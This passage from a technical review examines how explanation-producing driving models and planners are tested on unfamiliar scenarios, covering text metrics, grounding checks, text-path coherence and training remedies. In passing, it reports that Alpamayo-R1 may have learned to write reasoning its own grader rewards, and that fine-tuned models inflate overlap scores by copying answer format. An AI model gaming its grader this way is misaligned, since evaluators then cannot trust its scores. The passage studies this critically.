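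Rankings can also change from one test to another. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained three planners only on NAVSIM data, then ran them on the standard NAVSIM test, on its harder version and in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs streets from real photographs.

| Planner | NAVSIM, standard | NAVSIM, hard | HUGSIM |
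|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 83.6 | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.5 | 30.5 | 22.2 |
| Rap, reimplemented | 72.8 | 32.8 | 7.3 |

HUGSIM uses a different scoring formula, so the size of the drop in scores from NAVSIM means little. The rankings are more informative, with Rap last on the standard test, first on the hard one and last again in HUGSIM. A team that chose its planner using one of these tests could easily have picked one that does poorly on another, and the ranking on real roads may not match any of them.

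In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy in simulation under altered seasons, weather and lighting. Without further tuning, the policy then drove a full-size car on a rural road in a park and in a parking garage. This shows that a policy can transfer from simulation to a real car, but a demonstration in two places can't show whether failure rates in simulation predict real ones.

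Conference slides for *RoCA* from 2026 report open-loop tests on real nuScenes recordings. ORION, trained on simulated drives, had an average error of 0.98 metres. RoCA's training method reduced this to 0.68 metres without using real data, and adaptation with labelled real recordings reduced it to 0.44 metres. Much of the original error therefore came from things that a model can learn only, or at least more easily, from real roads.

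Testers can measure part of the simulator's effect on explanations by rebuilding a sample of ordinary recorded scenes in it, running the model on both versions and counting how often the stated reason changes. If the model's stated reason is a red light in the recording but a parked car in the simulated copy, its explanation for a simulated fallen tree is weak evidence of what it would output at a real one.

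## Judging explanations on unseen scenarios

When a model explains why the car stopped at a fallen tree, published tests mostly judge whether the explanation is right by using formulas to compare its words with a person's. The London test by Yuan and colleagues is the most direct evidence on how explanations hold up in unfamiliar traffic, but its reliance on such formulas makes its scores hard to interpret.

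The test compared ADAPT, RAG-Driver and a base model, all trained on the American drives in BDD-X. RAG-Driver receives two similar training drives along with each question. The base model is the same language model as RAG-Driver, but trained and tested without those examples. The 58 question-and-answer pairs came from London videos that a professional driving instructor had narrated.

| Model | Text | CIDEr, US | CIDEr, London | METEOR, US | METEOR, London |
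|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | action | 247.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| | justification | 102.6 | 8.6 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| Base model | action | 222.1 | 5.7 | – | 21.6 |
| | justification | 58.9 | 4.7 | – | 11.4 |
| RAG-Driver | action | 260.8 | 48.9 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
| | justification | 109.1 | 17.1 | 14.8 | 14.6 |

CIDEr and METEOR both measure how closely a model's text matches the human answer, and higher is better. ADAPT's CIDEr scores fell 91% for actions and 92% for justifications, while its METEOR scores for the same answers fell only 13% and 18%. RAG-Driver's CIDEr score for justifications fell 84%, while its METEOR score fell about 1%.

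The metrics disagree because they count different things. METEOR matches single words, accepts synonyms and other forms of a word, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered. CIDEr matches sequences of one to four words and gives each sequence the weight

ln(N / n)

where N is the number of clips in the test set and n is the number whose human answer contains the sequence. A phrase found in every human answer has a weight of zero, and a rare phrase has a large one.

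CIDEr is therefore very sensitive to phrasing, and the phrasing changed along with the traffic. Online workers typed the BDD-X answers, while the London answers come from an instructor's speech. Suppose the instructor said "holding back for the cyclist" and a model output "because a cyclist is ahead". The model's reason is right, but the two phrases share almost no word sequences. METEOR has the opposite weakness, since a sentence that gives the wrong cause can share most of its words with the correct sentence. The true loss of quality could be closer to either metric's figure.

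CIDEr also weights phrases differently in different test sets, so the same correct phrase can earn quite different scores. "Red light" has a weight of ln 20, or about 3.0, in a set where it appears in 5% of the human answers, but only ln 2, or about 0.7, in a set where it appears in half of them.

The sample is also tiny, at 58 answers. On the usual scale, an answer identical to the human one has a CIDEr score of 1,000, so a single exact match would add about 17 points to the average. That is as much as RAG-Driver's whole score for London justifications and twice ADAPT's. RAG-Driver came first and the base model last on both metrics, for both actions and justifications, which makes the ranking a little more credible. The scores fell in London, but this test can't show how much worse the explanations became.

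### Why word overlap cannot judge causes

A larger London test would make the scores more stable, but they would still measure wording. BLEU-4, another common metric, is the clearest example. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the model's sequences that also appear in the human answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises answers shorter than the human one.

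Suppose the traffic light at a junction has lost power. The human answer is "the car stops because the light is out", and the model's is "the car stops because the light is red". Seven of its eight words match, as do six of seven pairs, five of six triples and four of five sequences of four:

(7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

The highest possible score is 1. But the model has given the wrong cause, and the mistake matters because a car that waits for a dead light to turn green will be stuck there for a long time. A correct answer with different wording, "it halts since the signal has failed", shares only the word "the" with the human answer and scores 0.

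The BLEU-4 scores also suggest that phrasing accounts for part of the drop in London. ADAPT's score for actions fell from 34.6 to 0.0, which implies that no sequence of four words matched the instructor's. But its METEOR score was still 87% of its American score, because many of the individual words still matched.

Wagner and colleagues measured how well such metrics match short driving actions, such as "decelerate slightly", with paraphrases, such as "slowing down a little", and separate them from other actions. In English, BLEU was right 64% of the time and ROUGE-L, another overlap metric, 74%. LingoJudge, a language model trained to mark answers about driving, reached 98%. A much smaller classifier, which compares numerical representations of meaning, reached 99%. These tests used descriptions of what a car does. Reasons are more varied, so the better methods may do worse on justifications.

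Fine-tuning can raise overlap scores without improving the explanations. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that DriveLM, a fine-tuned driving model, scored misleadingly well on overlap metrics because it had learned the expected answer format. SFT trains a model to reproduce that format, so a team that judges an SFT model by an overlap metric such as BLEU is partly measuring how well the model copied the annotators' style.

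A language model can act as the judge instead. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with written marking rules and found that its scores separated good answers from bad ones better when it also received the question and facts about the scene. Without those facts, a judge can assess only whether a reason sounds plausible. Before they run the model, testers can supply these facts by listing the acceptable causes for each clip and the false ones a model is likely to give. For the dead traffic light, "the signal has no power" is acceptable, and "the light is red" and "traffic has stopped" are likely errors. The judge then records whether the explanation names an acceptable cause and whether it names a false one. People should mark a sample of the same answers to check the judge.

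### Checking whether the stated cause is there

Scoring an explanation against a list shows whether it agrees with the testers, but not how the model arrived at it. An explanation is grounded if it depends on what the scene shows. It is faithful if it gives the reason the driving system actually acted on. A model can name the right cause by luck, so both properties need their own tests.

The simplest check is to look in the video for the cause given in the explanation. Yuan and colleagues describe a clip in which RAG-Driver attributed a car's slowing down to a stop sign that did not exist. They suspect that the small model had learned a misleading correlation, or shortcut, from limited training data. A tester can catch such errors by listing every object and event in the explanation and looking for each one in the clip. A simulator has a list of everything in the scene, so software can do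 this check automatically.

A test question must not give the answer away. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) asked Video-LLaVA, the general video model from which RAG-Driver was fine-tuned, about six driving clips. It answered ordinary questions about three clips correctly. A misleading question led it to report a red light in a clip that had no traffic light. When they asked why a car was turning left (it was turning right), the model answered that the car was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic.

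The six clips were chosen by hand, so the results can't show how common such errors are. But they do give testers good reason to use a neutral question, such as "Why is the car doing this?", when measuring accuracy. Testers can ask questions with false premises separately and count an answer as correct only if it rejects the premise.

### Removing the cause

A stated cause can be present in the scene but irrelevant, such as a red light that applies to another lane. A better check than confirming that the cause is present is to remove it and see whether the explanation changes.

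Suppose a tester has 100 clips of a car stopping for a pedestrian and a copy of each with the pedestrian edited out. A model names a pedestrian in 90 of the originals and 70 of the edited clips. Its accuracy on the originals is 90%, but only the 20-point difference between the two sets depends on whether a pedestrian is there.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to make matched images of this kind. Some differed only in whether an object or person was present, others in the number of objects, their relative position or the direction they faced. The researchers tested VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters because larger ones are hard to run on a car's computer. They asked the models simple questions about the images instead of asking for explanations.

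They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers used to tell the matched images apart using a model's activations. These can help locate an error. If both the model and the probe miss a pedestrian, the visual information was probably lost or poorly encoded, which the researchers call a perceptual failure. If the probe detects the pedestrian but the model's answer is wrong, they call it a cognitive failure, because the model has not connected the information to the right words. A sharper camera image might help with a perceptual failure but would do little for a cognitive one.

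The probes could easily detect whether an object was present, from the middle layers of the image encoder through to the last layer of the language model. They were much less accurate at detecting which way it faced, and accuracy fell quickly with distance. An explanation model may therefore do well on "a car is ahead" and badly on "a distant car is turning towards us". However, like Cui and colleagues' city classifier, probes can find information that the model never uses, and they can also miss information that it stores in a more complicated form.

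Removing a pedestrian from a recording tests only whether the explanation is grounded, because the recorded driving reflects the human driver's reasons rather than the system's. Testing faithfulness requires the driving system to drive both versions of the scene. If the car stops only when the pedestrian is there, and the explanation changes too, that is good evidence that the explanation was faithful. If the explanation changes but the car still stops, the model detected the pedestrian, but the car may have stopped for something else.

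The result can be harder to interpret when the car has two reasons to stop. If the light is also red, the car should stop with or without the pedestrian. Testers then need to remove each cause separately and both together before concluding that either had no effect.

### Blanking the image

An easier check is to remove the whole image. Xie and colleagues did this in DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 question-and-answer pairs built from DriveLM's nuScenes-based questions. They tested 12 VLMs on clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, snow and camera failure, and completely black images.

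In the original dataset, the car was going straight in 78.6% of the questions about its behaviour, so a model could score well by always answering "going straight". They first resampled the data to balance the options. The table gives the accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Perception questions ask how another road user is moving and have three options, so guessing gives about 33%. Behaviour questions ask about the car's own speed and steering and have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

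| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

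On perception questions, four of the seven models did about as well with a black image as with a clean one. People given clean images answered the same kind of question correctly 93.3% of the time. The models could apparently guess from the wording, because the questions specified which camera had filmed the object and where it was in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 simply answered "going ahead" regardless of how the image was damaged.

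The behaviour results are weaker evidence. GPT-4o was right 25.5% of the time with clean images, which is no better than guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. The large falls on perception are also ambiguous. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL dropped well below the guessing rate, perhaps because they stopped choosing an option once the images showed nothing, which would be sensible even though it lowers the score.

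DriveBench also includes open questions, which are closer to explanations. GPT-3.5 marked the answers out of 100. On questions about what the car should do, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones, and DriveLM scored 68.7 and 65.2. Dolphins, another model fine-tuned for driving, scored higher with black images (61.0) than with clean ones (52.9). General advice such as keeping a safe distance is hard to mark wrong in any scene. On questions about what other road users would do next, DriveLM fell from 44.3 to 4.7. The same model can therefore need the image to score well on one type of question but not on another, so testers should run the "why" questions they intend to rely on with blank images.

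These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may use images better, though Cui and colleagues found the same problem in planners from 2026 with their grey-image test.

An unchanged average score does not prove that a model ignores the image, because the model could change its answers to half the questions and happen to get the same number right. For explanations, counting how often the stated cause stays the same is more informative. If a model outputs "because the light is red" for 40 clips and repeats it for 36 of them after testers blank the video, those 36 explanations had little to do with the video. Testers can also swap in a clip from another drive, which avoids the objection that a black frame is unlike anything the model has trained on.

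The best answer to a blank image is that it shows nothing. Xie and colleagues found that most models usually answered as if the picture were clear unless the question mentioned the damage. When the question stated how the image was damaged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points on average and LLaVA-NeXT's by almost 20, as models answered "cannot tell" more often. A scoring scheme that treats "cannot tell" as an error would favour models that guess.

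### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong explanations

These checks all apply to the text of the explanation. To judge a driving system, testers also have to record whether the car acted correctly, because the explanation can be right or wrong in either case. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the four possible combinations.

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | The car stops for a fallen tree, and the text names the tree. | The car turns right as it should, and the text describes a left turn to avoid oncoming traffic. |
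| Wrong action | The car drives through a red light, and the text states that it should have stopped. | The car drives through a red light, and the text states that the light turned green. |

Both examples of wrong explanations come from their tests with Video-LLaVA, while the example of a wrong action with a right explanation is hypothetical. They consider a wrong action with a wrong explanation the worst case because the explanation then hides the error.

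But an explanation in the bottom row can be "right" because it is true of the scene or because it is faithful to the system's reason for acting. "The car should have stopped because the light was red" is true of the scene, but it doesn't explain why the car kept going. If the driving system had mistaken the red light for a green one, "because the light is green" would be false but would faithfully explain the error. The second explanation would be more useful to an engineer, and the first to a passenger. Testers should therefore record truth and faithfulness separately.

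Testers also need to count the scenarios in each of the four combinations of right or wrong action and right or wrong explanation, instead of reporting two averages. Suppose a system takes the right action in 80 of 100 unseen scenarios and gives the right explanation in 80. If both are right in only 60, all 20 wrong actions come with a correct explanation, and someone who reads the log could find every one. If both are right in 80, all 20 wrong actions come with a wrong explanation, and the log doesn't help anyone find them. If the two kinds of error were independent, about 4 scenarios would have both. A number well above 4 would mean that the explanations tend to be wrong when the actions are.

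### Whether the car does what the text describes

A VLA's explanation can also contradict its action, whether or not the action is right. Wagner and colleagues built KITScenes LongTail to measure this. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded over two years in south-west Germany. Most show something rare or difficult, such as a road closure, an accident, roadworks, snow, heavy rain, night driving or overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour. It also includes some ordinary junctions where several manoeuvres are possible. The scores come from the 400 scenarios reserved for testing.

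Each model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "turn right", and produced text and a path for the next five seconds. The researchers' classifier extracted four actions from the text: the speed change and steering for the first three seconds, and the same for the last two. Fixed rules derived the same four actions from the path. For instance, at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, a path counted as straight if it ended less than 0.5 metres to either side of the car's initial direction. A scenario was fully coherent if all four actions from the text matched those from the path.

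The researchers scored the paths from 0 to 10 by comparing them with several reference paths. A path like the expert driver's gets up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, a reasonable manoeuvre that doesn't follow the instruction up to 4, and a crash 0. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with the results of closed-loop driving in a simulator. Distance from the expert's path, where lower is better, had a correlation of −0.45 with the same results.

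They then tested whether the words or the path gave the better plan. They turned the stated actions into a second path using a kinematic model, which calculates how a car moves under given steering and speed commands. The last column gives the share of disagreements in which this second path scored higher, excluding ties.

| Model | Fully coherent | Score of its own path | Score of its stated actions | Stated actions better |
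|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0% |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6% |
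| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1% |

The first four models were built for driving, the next three for robots and other physical systems, and the last three for general use.

#### How often words and path disagree

Even the most coherent model contradicted itself in about half the scenarios. Coherence also had little to do with driving quality. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenarios. When the general models wrote their reasoning in Spanish or Chinese, they were fully coherent in only 21% to 42% of scenarios.

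The highest and lowest coherence figures are the least reliable. The two models behind them, Cosmos-Reason2 and Molmo2-ER, often copied the car's past path into the answer instead of planning a new one. Wagner and colleagues replaced these copies with a straight path at constant speed, so the two figures partly reflect the replacement. The other eight models' figures range from 14% to 44%.

Full coherence is also a strict standard, because a single mismatch among the four actions fails the scenario. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions. If matches were independent, all four would agree in about 10% of scenarios (0.56⁴), so a full-coherence rate of 14% is roughly what one would expect.

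Some of the mismatches may come from how coherence was measured. The general models had to choose actions from a fixed list and state each one separately, while the driving models produced their usual reasoning, which did not have to mention steering and speed for both periods. The classifier did well on paraphrases of the listed actions, but free text that leaves an action out is harder to score. This could explain part of the low coherence of the two Alpamayo models, though probably not all of it, since the other experiments also point to a weak link between their text and their paths.

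#### Which of the two is the better plan

For eight of the ten models, the stated actions made a better plan than the model's own path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models reason well enough about what to do but fail to turn that reasoning into a path. This fits the earlier evidence that pretraining gives models plenty of knowledge for explaining a scene but very little for plotting a route in metres.

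However, the comparison favours the stated actions, because the researchers had tuned the kinematic model on expert drives from the same dataset to reflect how hard those drivers brake and steer. The models' own paths did not benefit from this tuning, and the general models had to write theirs as a list of 25 coordinates. A fairer test would also run the actions implied by each model's own path through the kinematic model. If this produced as large a gain as the stated actions did, the gain would come from the kinematic model and not from better reasoning. The gain also varies a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Luna gained only 0.05 points, which is less than the variation between its runs.

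The two Alpamayo models are the exceptions. Their paths scored about 0.4 points higher than their stated actions, so when the two differed, the path was usually better.

#### Whether the text affects the path

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the path depends on the text at all. They kept the reasoning from affecting the path in the Alpamayo models and cut it short in AutoVLA and OneVL. The score rose by 0.12 for Alpamayo 1.5, 0.04 for Alpamayo 2 and 0.16 for AutoVLA, and fell by 0.06 for OneVL. OneVL's result is unsurprising because a separate part of the model writes the text, and the path is generated without it.

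Another experiment corrupted the reasoning of the two Alpamayo models by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable, until the text was nonsense. One trace began "Slow for the" and continued with fragments of computer code and Chinese characters. The paths got somewhat worse, but the coherence between text and path fell far more. The models could still plan reasonable paths from the camera images, so the paths probably don't depend on most of the text's content. This agrees with the results of *CausalDriveBench*.

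These experiments also weaken the argument that reasoning in text helps driving models plan. Three of the four models that reason in text planned better in these rare scenarios than UniAD, DMAD and Epona, which do not. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, which was worse than UniAD's 3.29. But the reasoning models planned about as well without their text, so the advantage of those three must come mostly from something else, such as more training data or a larger model.

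#### What this means for explanations

An explanation model can describe a sensible response to an unfamiliar scene but produce a different driving action. At a closed lane, its explanation might be that the car will slow down and steer left, while the car's path continues straight ahead at the same speed. Because the described response is sensible, the explanation would pass a test that scores only text, even though it doesn't explain what the car is doing.

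Wagner and colleagues are more optimistic. They call reasoning traces "a more trustworthy audit surface than commonly assumed", because the traces usually describe better actions than the models carry out. That makes the text useful as a source of plans, and if a system drove by executing its stated actions, its behavior would match its text by design. However, a good plan that the car does not follow is misleading when auditing an existing system, because an auditor who reads "the car slows for the closed lane" needs to know that the car slowed.

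Coherence would not be enough either, because the measure compares only actions, not the reasons given for them. SimLingo's failure in Fail2Drive, where it predicted a lower speed but gave a false reason, could count as coherent. So could a VLA that outputs "slow down because the light is red" at a fallen tree and then slows down. Rerunning the model without the tree could expose the false reason.

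## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

When a model explains a stop at a fallen tree with "because the light is red", the right remedy depends on the cause of the error. A model that has never trained on blocked roads needs examples of them. A model that gives the same reason for a blank image needs training that doesn't reward guessing. If the explanation is right but the car does something else, the training has to penalise the mismatch. Most of the evidence for remedies concerns trajectories, so the effect on explanations often has to be inferred.

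### Adding the missing scenarios

The simplest remedy for a gap in the data is to add examples of the missing situations. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 stops, 5 for blocked roads and the rest for red lights. A model that uses the scene to distinguish the two causes lowers its average loss by about 0.004 nats per stop, by the earlier calculation. If developers add 500 stops at blocked roads, the reduction rises to about 0.19 nats, 45 times as much.

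The new justifications have to mention the blockage, or the model will learn to attribute these stops to queues. The new clips also have to include counterexamples, such as the car driving past a fallen tree beside an open road. Without them, the model may learn to stop for any tree, much as PlanT 2.0 learned to swerve for anything standing where a traffic cone usually stands.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) measured what two sets of driving data contributed to a VLA with 3 billion parameters. One set was 83 hours of ordinary driving from Japan, and the other was 11 hours of rare scenarios from Waymo's American recordings. The model was tested on rare Waymo scenarios, for each of which human experts had rated three possible paths. The model's path received the rating of the nearest expert-rated path, or a lower score if it strayed too far from that path. Scores range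 from 4 to 10.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| No driving data | 5.59 |
| Japan only | 7.74 |
| Waymo rare scenarios only | 7.95 |
| Both | 8.12 |
| Both, without written explanations | 7.94 |

The human drivers' paths scored 8.13, and a small network given only the car's motion scored 7.47. Within this narrow range, 11 hours of rare scenarios raised the score more than 83 ordinary hours, and combining the two worked best. However, the Waymo recordings also matched the test in country, cameras and kinds of scenario. The result supports adding clips to fill a known gap, but it can't show that those clips help with scenarios nobody thought to add.

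#### Training beyond human demonstrations

Some gaps are hard to fill with recordings because human drivers rarely make the mistakes a car must recover from. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from the carmaker Xiaomi that learns without copying human paths, though the planner produces no explanations.

Training starts with a teacher model that receives the exact positions of road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights. The teacher drives in simulations that begin from recorded scenes and learns by trial and error from a reward for safe, legal and comfortable progress. This closed-loop training gives it practice at recovering from its own errors. A second model, which receives only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's paths. Developers can give the teacher different destinations in the same scene, so one recording yields several paths.

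On the standard NAVSIM test, a small version of the camera planner scored 93.9 when it copied human paths, 93.6 when it copied the teacher's, and 94.4 when it copied the teacher's paths to varied destinations. Copying the teacher therefore improved the score only when the teacher supplied paths that the recordings lacked. The differences are small, and the comparison gives no margins of error.

Xiaomi also added 237,000 simulated scenes that differ from the recorded driving. The full-size planner then improved on most tests.

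| Test | Without simulated scenes | With simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, standard | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| NAVSIM, hard | 51.5 | 57.1 |
| HUGSIM, easy | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| HUGSIM, medium | 47.2 | 60.5 |
| HUGSIM, hard | 16.0 | 24.7 |
| HUGSIM, extreme | 28.7 | 27.6 |

On the hard NAVSIM test, the whole gain came from scenes redrawn from positions off the recorded path, where the score rose from 60.8 to 69.1. In the original scenes, the score fell from 84.1 to 82.3. Part of the planner also learns to predict the components of the standard NAVSIM score, so its NAVSIM results partly reflect that training. HUGSIM is a more independent test because Xiaomi did no tuning for it, and there the simulated scenes helped at every difficulty level except the most extreme.

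To use this method for an explanation model, developers would have to write new explanations, because the annotator's reason no longer fits if the teacher turns left where the human driver went straight. They could check each new reason in a simulator by removing the supposed cause and running the teacher again.

### Retrieving similar drives

Retrieval gives the model relevant examples at the moment it has to answer. RAG-Driver condenses each clip's video features and motion readings into a list of 1,024 numbers. Before use, Yuan and colleagues train the network that produces these lists so that clips with similarly worded explanations end up close together. The system then compares a new clip q with every stored clip s by cosine similarity:

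similarity(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖)

The numerator multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' magnitudes. The system puts the video, motion readings and human explanations from the two most similar drives in the prompt before the new clip.

If the lists had only three entries, for stopping, a traffic light and an obstacle, a car stopping at a fallen tree would be written as (1, 0, 1). The store contains no examples of blocked roads.

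| Stored drive | Entries | Similarity to the fallen tree |
|---|---|---|
| Stop behind a queue | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| Stop at a red light | (1, 1, 0) | 0.50 |
| Drive through a green light | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The queue and the red light go into the prompt, and both supply the wrong reason. RAG-Driver always uses the two closest drives, even if neither is similar, so retrieval may make the familiar mistake more likely when the store has nothing relevant. A minimum similarity would let the system leave out poor matches, but developers would need to check that unfamiliar scenes get low scores. The network that measures similarity learned from the same drives as the explanation model, and it might score a fallen tree as very similar to a queue.

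On American clips, retrieval raised the CIDEr score for justifications from 58.9 to 83.1 when the search used only video features, and to 109.1 when it used the learned combination of video and motion. Retrieving one drive instead of two lowered the score to 99.3. But the search favours drives with similarly worded explanations, so copied phrasing probably accounts for some of the gain. It may also account for some of RAG-Driver's lead in London.

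Retrieval can't just be added to a finished model either. When Yuan and colleagues gave retrieved drives to a model that had trained without them, it produced random strings. Input length also limited the number of examples, because each took about 1,800 of the 4,096 tokens available. Language models with longer inputs could use more.

Retrieval is attractive for unfamiliar traffic mainly because developers can add a scenario class without retraining. Five clips of blocked roads barely affect the training loss, but a single stored clip could be enough if the search finds it. The London test didn't examine this, because the store held only American drives. Yuan and colleagues trained the search network further with London samples, which raised the London justification score from 17.1 to 19.0, but London was then no longer wholly new to the system. A better test would remove blocked roads from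 both the training data and the store, measure the failures, then add blocked roads to the store alone and measure again.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

SFT trains a model to assign high probability to an annotator's words. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a reward function scores them, so developers can reward properties that the SFT loss leaves out, such as agreement between the text and the path.

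Many driving teams use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same input. Suppose a model generates four answers for the fallen tree. The reward gives one point for naming the tree and one point if the path matches the stated action. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the set of rewards in the group. Here the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.71.

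| Answer | Path | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, a tree blocks the road | stops | 2 | +1.41 |
| Stop, a tree blocks the road | drives on | 1 | 0 |
| Stop, the light is red | stops | 1 | 0 |
| Drive on, the light is green | stops | 0 | −1.41 |

Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. To limit the change, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move an answer's probability far in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to the version SFT produced. The penalty therefore does nothing to restore knowledge that SFT has already damaged.

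If all four answers give the red light as the reason and all four paths stop, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the clip. If a model names the tree 1% of the time, the chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one correct reason is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If it names the tree 20% of the time, the chance rises to 83%. GRPO therefore works best on scenarios that the model already gets right occasionally. If a scenario is completely beyond the model, the model needs examples first.

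#### Alpamayo-R1

*Alpamayo-R1* lists four problems that SFT leaves unsolved. The model may learn the errors in automatically written reasoning traces, or memorise common reasoning patterns that fail in new scenarios. It may name causes that are not in the scene. Its text may also not match its path, because the loss has no term that compares them.

NVIDIA's reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades each trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference trace. A set of rules gives 1 if the path matches the action in the text and 0 if it doesn't. The third part penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion. NVIDIA tested combinations of these parts on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using the answer that the model ranked most likely out of six.

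| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency come from the third row. Adding the safety reward reduces them to 42% and 34%, but close encounters are then almost half as common as after SFT, so this version seems better to put in a car.

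The second row shows the risk of training explanations alone. The reasoning grade rose by the full 45%, but the text and the path agreed less often than before. A team that checked only the text would have missed this decline.

NVIDIA reported these results itself, and the model that graded the reasoning also supplied the training reward. Training may therefore have taught Alpamayo-R1 to write reasoning that this grader scores highly, as well as to reason better. The consistency score appears to use the same rules as the consistency reward, so it has the same weakness. The grader also compares each trace with a reference, so a trace that repeats a wrong reason from the reference still earns a reward.

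One pair of examples suggests a real change. At a construction site, the fine-tuned model described following a red car in smooth traffic, but after reinforcement learning it described moving right to avoid the barriers. However, construction was already a scenario class in the dataset. NVIDIA tested the model in regions separate from those used for training, so the gains may hold in new places, but the results don't show whether they extend to new scenario classes. Alpamayo 2, a later model in the family, was fully coherent in only 14% of Wagner and colleagues' rare scenarios, under a stricter measure.

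#### Poutine and LaViPlan

Rowe and colleagues applied GRPO to Poutine using fewer than 500 human-rated scenarios. At this stage they rewarded only the path, not the written reasoning. On the official test, the overall score rose from 7.91 to 7.99, and the average error over five seconds fell from 2.94 to 2.74 metres. But the score fell in three of eleven categories: construction, manoeuvres across several lanes, and a set of particularly hard scenarios that Waymo had picked by hand, where it dropped from 7.04 to 6.89. Chance could explain some of these small changes, but they don't support the idea that reinforcement learning helps most where traffic is strangest.

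In *LaViPlan*, Oh (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter VLM on 4,344 images of roadworks, then used another 1,086 for GRPO. The reward depended on the answer's format and the path's accuracy. Oh also tested the model on CODA-LM, a collection of unusual road scenes. CODA-LM has no recorded paths, so Oh used a safety score from 0 to 1, based on how often and how deeply a predicted path enters the boxes drawn around objects. The score is relative to the other models in the comparison.

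In the table, errors are percentages of the image size, and the ratios give the mix of straight and curved paths used for reinforcement learning.

| Training | Error, straight paths | Error, curved paths | Safety, unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 4,344 images | 4.12 | 5.31 | – |
| SFT, 5,430 images | 4.52 | 5.66 | 0.60 |
| SFT + GRPO, 9:1 | 3.84 | 5.05 | 0.58 |
| SFT + GRPO, 7:3 | 5.55 | 6.70 | 0.64 |
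| SFT + GRPO, 6:4 | 3.62 | 4.83 | 0.45 |

The fairest comparison for roadworks is between the first and last rows, because both models had the same SFT stage. Reinforcement learning cut the error by 12% on straight paths and 9% on curved ones. However, SFT on all 5,430 images did worse than SFT on 4,344. The difference was nearly as large as the improvement from reinforcement learning, and the reason for it is unclear from the results.

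The version that did best on roadworks had the lowest safety score of the fine-tuned models in unusual scenes. The version with the best safety score had a larger roadworks error than SFT alone. That larger error may come from an unstable run or a mistake in the results, because the same version came closer than SFT to the correct final point. Either way, no version did best on both tests, and changing the mix moved the safety score by far more than the best version's 0.04 lead over SFT.

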